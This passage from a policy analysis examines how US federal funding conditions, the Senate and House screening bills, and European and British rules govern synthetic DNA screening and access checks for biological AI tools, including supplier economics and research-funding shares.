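The direct costs look modest. If each application took as long as NIH estimates for a first request to its genomic database, enrolling all twelve people in the virology laboratory would take 15 hours of staff time, and renewing their enrollment would take about six and a half hours a year. Subscriptions and legal review would add to the cost. Training and record-keeping could cost more than the forms, and a funder that wants training and records should pay for them as part of the grant.

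Reproducibility is a stronger objection. Scientists want others to be able to repeat their published predictions, but a developer can change or retire a hosted model without consulting its users. Carter and Butchello say that developers should, whenever possible, accept transparency, reproducibility and further development as legitimate reasons for access, including access to the full model. The definition of a verified tool makes this possible by allowing controlled downloads. For models that are already public, the only practical answer is an exemption, which is another reason to prefer version C to version B.

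Small institutions are most at risk. Half the programmes Lavinda studied admitted only certain types of institution, and Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour well-resourced universities over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They suggest accepting different kinds of evidence and having a human reviewer consider unusual applications. A funder could go further and excuse a grantee that applied for access in good faith and was refused. Otherwise a small college could lose its federal grant because a private company turned it down, even though the funder had already judged its scientists good enough to support.

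## Who a funding condition does not reach, and the laws that would reach them

Federal funding conditions do not bind scientists who have no federal funding. Businesses paid for about three-quarters of US research and development in 2024 and the federal government for less than a fifth, according to estimates in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. The federal share is far higher than this in university biology and far lower in companies.

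### How much research the money covers

American universities spent $66.8 billion on life-science research in the 2024 fiscal year. The federal government paid for 55 per cent of it, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*.

| Source of money | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
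| Federal government | 36.6 | 55% |
| Universities' own funds | 16.1 | 24% |
| Businesses | 4.3 | 6% |
| Non-profit organisations | 4.1 | 6% |
| State and local governments | 3.5 | 5% |
| Other | 2.2 | 3% |

The federal share was 61 per cent in the biological and biomedical sciences, but only 36 per cent in agricultural science.

Agencies have not yet settled how much of this research the November 2026 policy, NSTM-6, will cover. If it applies only to purchases made with federal money, about $30 billion of university research a year falls outside it. If one federal life-science grant binds the whole university, the policy covers nearly all of the $66.8 billion, because very few research universities receive no federal money.

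The federal government paid for only about 4 per cent of companies' research and development in 2023, or $32 billion of $722 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. Aerospace firms received $19 billion of the federal money. Computer and electronics makers and firms that sell research services received another $6 billion between them. That left about $6 billion for every other industry, including pharmaceuticals. Companies' total research and development grew to $765 billion in 2024, according to SSTI's *Useful Stats*.

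A drug company with a single federal life-science award is still a recipient, so the condition may bind more companies than the 4 per cent suggests. The survey also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, and many biotechnology start-ups are that small.

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins cite a much higher estimate of the federal share, from the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande, that federal money pays for 75 per cent of life-science research in the United States. They give no calculation to support this figure, which is hard to reconcile with a share of 55 per cent in universities and a very small one in companies. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives a narrower estimate, that about 25 per cent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. This figure is more useful for biosecurity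 and also more believable, since companies spend 79 per cent of their research money on developing products and so plausibly do less of the basic work on dangerous microbes.

### Outsiders and insiders

Under NSTM-6, privately funded laboratories, companies without federal awards and private individuals may buy synthetic DNA from any supplier that will sell to them. Foreign buyers may do the same unless they are spending American grant money. Anyone who already owns an older benchtop synthesizer can keep using it, with or without a grant. A funding condition on AI tools would not cover people without a grant, who make up nearly all of a large developer's customers.

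Mehta and Hopkins mention two incidents involving people of this kind. In 2006, a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order properly, as *The Guardian* reported. More recently, federal agents found an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas. A newspaper has no research grant to lose, and the people who ran the laboratory presumably had none either.

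If the 25 per cent estimate is right, federal money supports three-quarters of American research on human pathogens, so the condition still reaches most of the people best able to misuse synthetic DNA. A funded virologist has training, equipment and colleagues to ask for help, all of which an amateur would struggle to get. The users whom Anthropic blocked for evading its biosecurity safeguards were also working scientists, according to the company.

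The condition has a more modest effect on these insiders. A supplier that checks a university virologist will usually find a real person with a legitimate reason to order viral genes. The check may not reveal a bad intention, but the screener's report and the supplier's eight-year record would help investigators trace the order later. A scientist who knows this may be less tempted to place such an order.

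### Whether suppliers treat everyone alike

Supporters of funding conditions expect suppliers that screen orders from federal grantees to screen all other orders too. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicts that a rule covering whole institutions and all relevant federal research funding would "rapidly drive market adoption". But a supplier could screen grantees' orders without screening anyone else's.

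The supplier begins by deciding whether federal customers are worth the trouble. Suppose a company sells $20 million of DNA a year and keeps 40 cents of each dollar after production costs, and that verified screening would cost it $500,000 a year. Screening pays if the profit from grantees exceeds its cost:

grantees' share of sales × $20 million × 0.4 > $500,000

Signing up is therefore worthwhile for the company only if grantees make up more than 6.25 per cent of its sales. At 30 per cent, it would protect $2.4 million of profit and would sign up. At 2 per cent, it would protect $160,000 and would do better to give up its university customers. These numbers are invented, but every supplier will have a threshold like this, and those below it will have no reason to change.

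A company that signs up will probably screen the sequences its privately funded customers order too, because the software is already in place and sorting customers by source of funding is a nuisance. It is less likely to extend customer checks to them, because each check takes staff time.

It is unclear whether the supplier will have this choice. NTI writes that a supplier must screen "every order" of 50 nucleotides or more to qualify under NSTM-6, which could be taken to include private orders. But NTI also writes that nothing requires a supplier with both kinds of customer to screen everyone. The agencies that certify suppliers should settle this. If they required a company to screen all its orders to be certified, they would not have to rely on the practice spreading voluntarily.

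Mehta and Hopkins report that large suppliers commonly screened orders by 2024. They also report that two major Chinese companies, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, have joined the industry consortium and attest to screening, although China has no national guidance on it. So companies will screen without a law. But some started in the late 2000s out of concern about biosecurity, their reputations and future regulation. That was well before any federal grant required screening, so the funding condition was not what led them to start.

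Smaller suppliers have screened inconsistently, and some American companies have done very little checking. A January briefing by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cites recent tests in which several US companies were willing to ship fragments of tightly controlled viruses to home addresses without asking any questions. These tests are weak evidence of what a settled rule could achieve, because the 2024 framework's purchasing rule was due to start only in April 2025 and President Trump ordered a replacement nine days later. Screening abroad is worse. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so, though a company that screens would have good reason to advertise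 it.

Three of the careful companies, Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks, have endorsed S. 3741, the Senate bill that would make screening compulsory, according to Senator Cotton's office. NTI points out that NSTM-6's own preamble describes responsible firms competing against firms that skip safeguards. These companies would have less need of a law if conditions on grantees had already led the rest of the market to screen.

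Mehta and Hopkins make the best case for a wider effect. American buyers make 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and they argue that US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since foreign companies would have to comply to sell in the US. That argument works well for a law covering the whole American market but is weaker for a funding condition, because drug companies and contract research firms make many of the purchases. If grantees made a third of American purchases, they would account for only 10 to 13 per cent of the world market.

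Some spillover is likely, then, and it will be strongest among large suppliers with many university customers. Unfortunately, most of those companies screened already.

### One per cent of NIH's money

The same reasoning gives a much worse result for AI. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, paid for $35.5 billion of university research in fiscal year 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). If grantees spent 1 per cent of that on verified-access AI tools, it would come to $355 million a year.

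Suppose that grantees paid all of this money to one developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, which is roughly right for the largest AI companies in 2026. They would provide 0.7 per cent of its revenue, or less than three days' worth. If three such companies shared the money equally, each would get about 0.24 per cent of its revenue. A larger starting figure would make little difference, since even 1 per cent of NIH's whole budget, which is a little under $50 billion, would be only about 1 per cent of one developer's revenue.

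A DNA supplier that earns 30 per cent of its revenue from a funder's grantees has a strong financial reason to meet the funder's requirements, but an AI developer that earns less than 1 per cent from them would lose very little by ignoring an inconvenient one. NIH could not use its grantees' purchases to make such a developer restrict its public model or check its other customers. The large developers do run verification programmes for biologists, but for reasons that have little to do with grant money.

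Grantees' spending would matter more to small companies that sell specialised tools. If a developer of protein-design software had revenue of $10 million, 1 per cent of the $355 million would make up more than a third of it. Such a company might well add identity checks to keep its university customers. A funder that wants to influence AI access through purchasing should start with these companies, although many specialised tools are free to download, so their developers have no sales to lose.

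### What other funders could add

Foundations and charities are the obvious partners for a federal funder. Non-profit organisations paid for $4.1 billion of university life-science research in 2024. If they all adopted the federal condition on DNA purchases, the share of university spending under such a condition would rise from 55 to 61 per cent. State and local governments could raise it to 66 per cent by adopting it too.

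The gain inside universities would be smaller than that if NSTM-6 turns out to bind whole institutions. Foundations could do more by attaching the condition to grants for independent institutes, start-ups and foreign laboratories that receive no American public money. The Bio Funders Compact would be a sensible place to agree on a common clause, but it would need many more members than its three original signatories for the clause to have a noticeable effect on DNA suppliers.

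The British government's screening guidance is voluntary, and Mehta and Hopkins write that it has no enforcement comparable to the American funding requirement. UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, could add some enforcement by making the guidance a condition of its grants. This would not need a new law, and universities that also hold American grants will soon have to buy from approved suppliers for that work anyway.

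European research programmes such as Horizon Europe could do the same. Such a condition might not last long, because the European Union is considering a law that would bind suppliers directly. But it could take effect before the law, and it would also cover funded partners outside the Union, whose suppliers might sell nothing to European customers and so not be bound by the law.

None of these funders could change a large AI developer's conduct through purchasing power alone. Even if non-profits spent all their university life sciences funding on AI, it would equal about 8 per cent of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion. They can, however, make access checks a condition of grants to build biological AI models, where the recipient is the tool's developer and needs the money.

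### What the Senate bill would require

S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would put the duty to screen on sellers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January. It would cover anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and anyone who produces and sells synthesis machines, including resellers. A German company with American customers would be covered too.

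The Secretary of Commerce would have a year to write the regulations and would have to review them at least every two years. Suppliers would have to screen orders for listed sequences of concern and verify that customers have a legitimate purpose and are who they claim to be. They would also need a way to submit information about suspicious orders to a shared system run by Commerce or an independent body. The system could connect related orders at different companies without exposing customers' private designs. As far as the published summaries show, NSTM-6 includes no such system.

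Commerce would audit suppliers and test them at random intervals with simulated orders. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its certification. To limit the burden on ordinary science, the bill would let suppliers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with good records, and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products.

The Attorney General could sue a supplier that broke the rules or gave false information. A court could order the supplier to stop, or award damages of up to $750,000 against a company and $500,000 against an individual. The text is unclear on whether the limit applies to each unlawful order or to the supplier's conduct as a whole, which would matter a great deal to a large company. It also refers to a grace-period clause by a number that does not exist.

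The bill also keeps a rule for buyers, under which anyone who receives federal funds could buy synthetic DNA only from a supplier that complies. Read literally, this rule applies even to a farmer with a crop subsidy, so it goes far beyond the life-science funding that NSTM-6 covers. But the bill allows court action only for breaches of the screening and customer-verification rules, so an agency that caught a grantee buying from a supplier that does not comply would still have to rely on the remedies in its grant terms.

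| Who obtains the DNA | Does NSTM-6 apply? | Would S. 3741 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded university laboratory | Yes | Yes, through the supplier and the buyer rule |
| Company or laboratory with no federal money | No | Yes, through the supplier |
| Private individual | No | Yes, through the supplier |
| Foreign buyer with no US grant | No | Probably, if the supplier also sells in the United States |
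| Owner of an older benchtop synthesizer | No | No, unless the owner sells the machine on |

The entry for foreign buyers is uncertain because the bill defines a supplier by its American sales but does not limit screening to American orders. A company that sold only abroad would be exempt. NTI wants Congress to state plainly that the rules also cover sales to foreign customers.

Neither measure covers older machines. To cover them, Congress would have to regulate their owners, perhaps by requiring registration, and S. 3741 does not do that.

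### Where the bills stand

A second bill, H.R. 10197, is before the House. Its stated purpose is to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". Its sponsors introduced it on 31 August 2026, and the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to *H.R. 10197* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker PolicySoup. The Senate sent S. 3741 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

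Neither bill had passed by the November elections. On 12 November, NTI called on sponsors and committee leaders to combine the two, aiming for the merged bill to become law early in the next Congress. It wants that bill to cover every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, with Commerce writing the rules and NIST testing the screeners, including against AI-designed sequences. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

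Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, proposed mandatory standards in the Securing Gene Synthesis Act in 2023. Mehta and Hopkins describe S. 3741 as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. They also warn that Congress has been passing very few laws, and that disputes between committees can stop even bipartisan bills. S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 are before different committees, which is normal but gives two chairmen a say in the final version.

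California has moved faster with its new law, AB 1864. The state is a good place to try such a law because 34 per cent of the country's company research happens there. But the June text of the bill relied on the 2024 federal framework, which the White House replaced five weeks after the bill became law. Suppliers may therefore have to meet the old federal standard for the state and the new one for federal grantees.

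### Europe, Britain and New Zealand

The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. As Mehta and Hopkins describe it, the Act would require every business that sells or manufactures synthetic nucleic acids in the European Union to screen. Each member state would enforce the rules in its own territory and audit suppliers according to the risk they pose. Mehta and Hopkins expect the Act to be adopted in 2027.

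The proposed fines can be much heavier than the American ones, at up to 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue. For a supplier with revenue of $200 million, the maximum would be $10 million, compared with $750,000 for a single award under S. 3741. The two maximums are equal at revenue of $15 million, and below that the American one is higher. A percentage makes more sense for an industry with both very large and very small firms, because a fixed sum can be trivial for a large firm and ruinous for a small one.

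Enforcement by member states is the weaker part of the European plan. Some governments will have experienced inspectors and others will have to train them, and a careless supplier could look for a country that audits lightly. The American bill avoids this by giving enforcement to one department.

Britain published its guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. It recommends screening sequences and customers, with closer checks where the risk is higher. Mehta and Hopkins compare it to the voluntary guidance that the US health department issued in 2023. British companies are not legally required to follow it. There may be a good economic case for going further. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a UK-focused analysis which found that screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent.

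Disputes over other parts of a bill can delay a screening requirement. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would make screening compulsory, but the argument over its provisions on genetically modified organisms has held up the whole bill. The American bills are mostly about synthesis, which should make them easier to pass.

### The open letter of June 2026

The most visible support for a law was an open letter released on 3 June 2026 and organised by two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The text and signatures are in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the letter, as did Meta's chief AI officer. So did the heads of two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and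 Ansa Biotechnologies, and a senior executive of a third, ATUM.

The signatories ask Congress to require suppliers and machine manufacturers to screen requests and verify customers before shipping. They also want suppliers to keep records of orders and sequences so that investigators can trace a threat that passes the initial screening. S. 3741 does not explicitly require record-keeping, though Commerce could perhaps include it in its screening rules. NSTM-6 is closer to the letter on this point because it requires eight years of record-keeping.

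The letter states that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, but it calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". It argues that the case for screening does not depend on any view of AI. This probably explains why it was signed by people who disagree about much else, including Sayash Kapoor, a well-known sceptic of claims about AI's power.

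Some of the signatories would benefit from a law. It would cost AI companies nothing, since the duties would all fall on DNA suppliers, and it would let the AI companies argue that someone else can still stop a dangerous project after their models have helped it. Twist already screens and would benefit if its rivals had to pay for the same work. Aclid, whose founder signed, sells screening software. These interests do not make the letter wrong, and Nobel laureates and former security officials with no obvious stake signed it too. But support from companies that would gain from a rule is weaker evidence for it than support from companies that would have to change.

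The signatories also include grantmakers, such as the heads of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the head of life sciences at the OpenAI Foundation. Without waiting for Congress, they could require their own grantees to use suppliers that screen orders.

### The case against a mandate

The main alternative in Congress is to write standards that companies can choose to adopt. The House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* promotes a bill that would support voluntary standards and let NIST organise a consortium of companies, academics, non-profits and users, as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation". The bill has gone further than either compulsory bill, crossing to the Senate on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025).

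The argument for this approach is that nobody can sensibly compel screening until there is a reliable way to measure it. Mehta and Hopkins, who favour a mandate, partly agree. They warn that requirements without validated tests could create paperwork and add little security, and that compelling the use of outside screeners too early could shrink the market. But they think NIST's work is now far enough along for a mandate. A sceptic could reply that NIST has not yet verified any screener under NSTM-6, and that Congress would learn a lot by watching the first year.

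Cost is another objection, particularly for small suppliers. A new compliance officer's salary takes a much larger share of sales at a company that sells $2 million a year than at Twist, so large firms may welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors. Hovde and colleagues reply that uniform standards help prevent this kind of capture. They have a point, because a published standard is harder for incumbents to shape in their favor than a private arrangement, and small firms can hire an outside screener. It would still be wise to give the smallest suppliers extra time or free technical help. S. 3741 offers help on request, including with orders whose screening results are ambiguous.

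Their figure of £3.50 in benefits for each £1 should carry less weight. Any such estimate depends on the monetary cost of a catastrophe and its likelihood with and without screening, and nobody knows either well. The analysis was also about Britain, and Hovde and colleagues only expect the American result to be broadly similar.

A mandate could also become outdated. Mehta and Hopkins note that AI tools may make screening against fixed lists obsolete. S. 3741 seems designed with this in mind, since it includes an expedited procedure for adding sequences and directs NIST to develop models that predict what a sequence does. Commerce would still have to use these powers promptly, and the long delay over NSTM-6 gives little confidence that federal deadlines will be met.

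On balance, the case for a law is stronger than the case for voluntary standards alone. The industry has had a voluntary protocol since 2009, and companies that ignore it can still sell viral fragments to strangers. Better standards would help companies that already want to screen but give the others no new reason to. The objections about timing and small firms are good reasons for Congress to phase in the duties, but they don't require it to drop them.

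### Identity checks for AI tools

No US law or pending bill appears to require developers of biological AI tools to check who their users are. S. 3741 requires identity checks only for customers who buy synthetic nucleic acids or the machines that make them. Under the bill, someone could use an AI model to design a protein without an identity check and would face one only when ordering the gene. AI executives signed the June letter, but it does not ask Congress to regulate their products. According to Mehta and Hopkins's summary of its screening provisions, the European proposal also places the duty on businesses that sell or make nucleic acids.

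S. 3741 might lead to such a rule indirectly. It would direct OSTP to review the government's biosecurity powers within 90 days of enactment and then recommend any new ones needed. NIST would also set up a "governance sandbox", where outside experts could help test different ways of overseeing biotechnology. Neither provision mentions AI access, but both could cover it.

A law requiring developers to verify users of their most capable biology models would reach the people a grant condition misses, including companies, individuals and foreign customers. It would also prevent the developers it covers from gaining a commercial advantage by skipping verification. Congress would have to decide which models to cover, which is harder than defining synthetic DNA because a general-purpose chatbot may be better at biology than a tool built for it. For an open-weight model, the developer would have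 to start verifying users before the first download.
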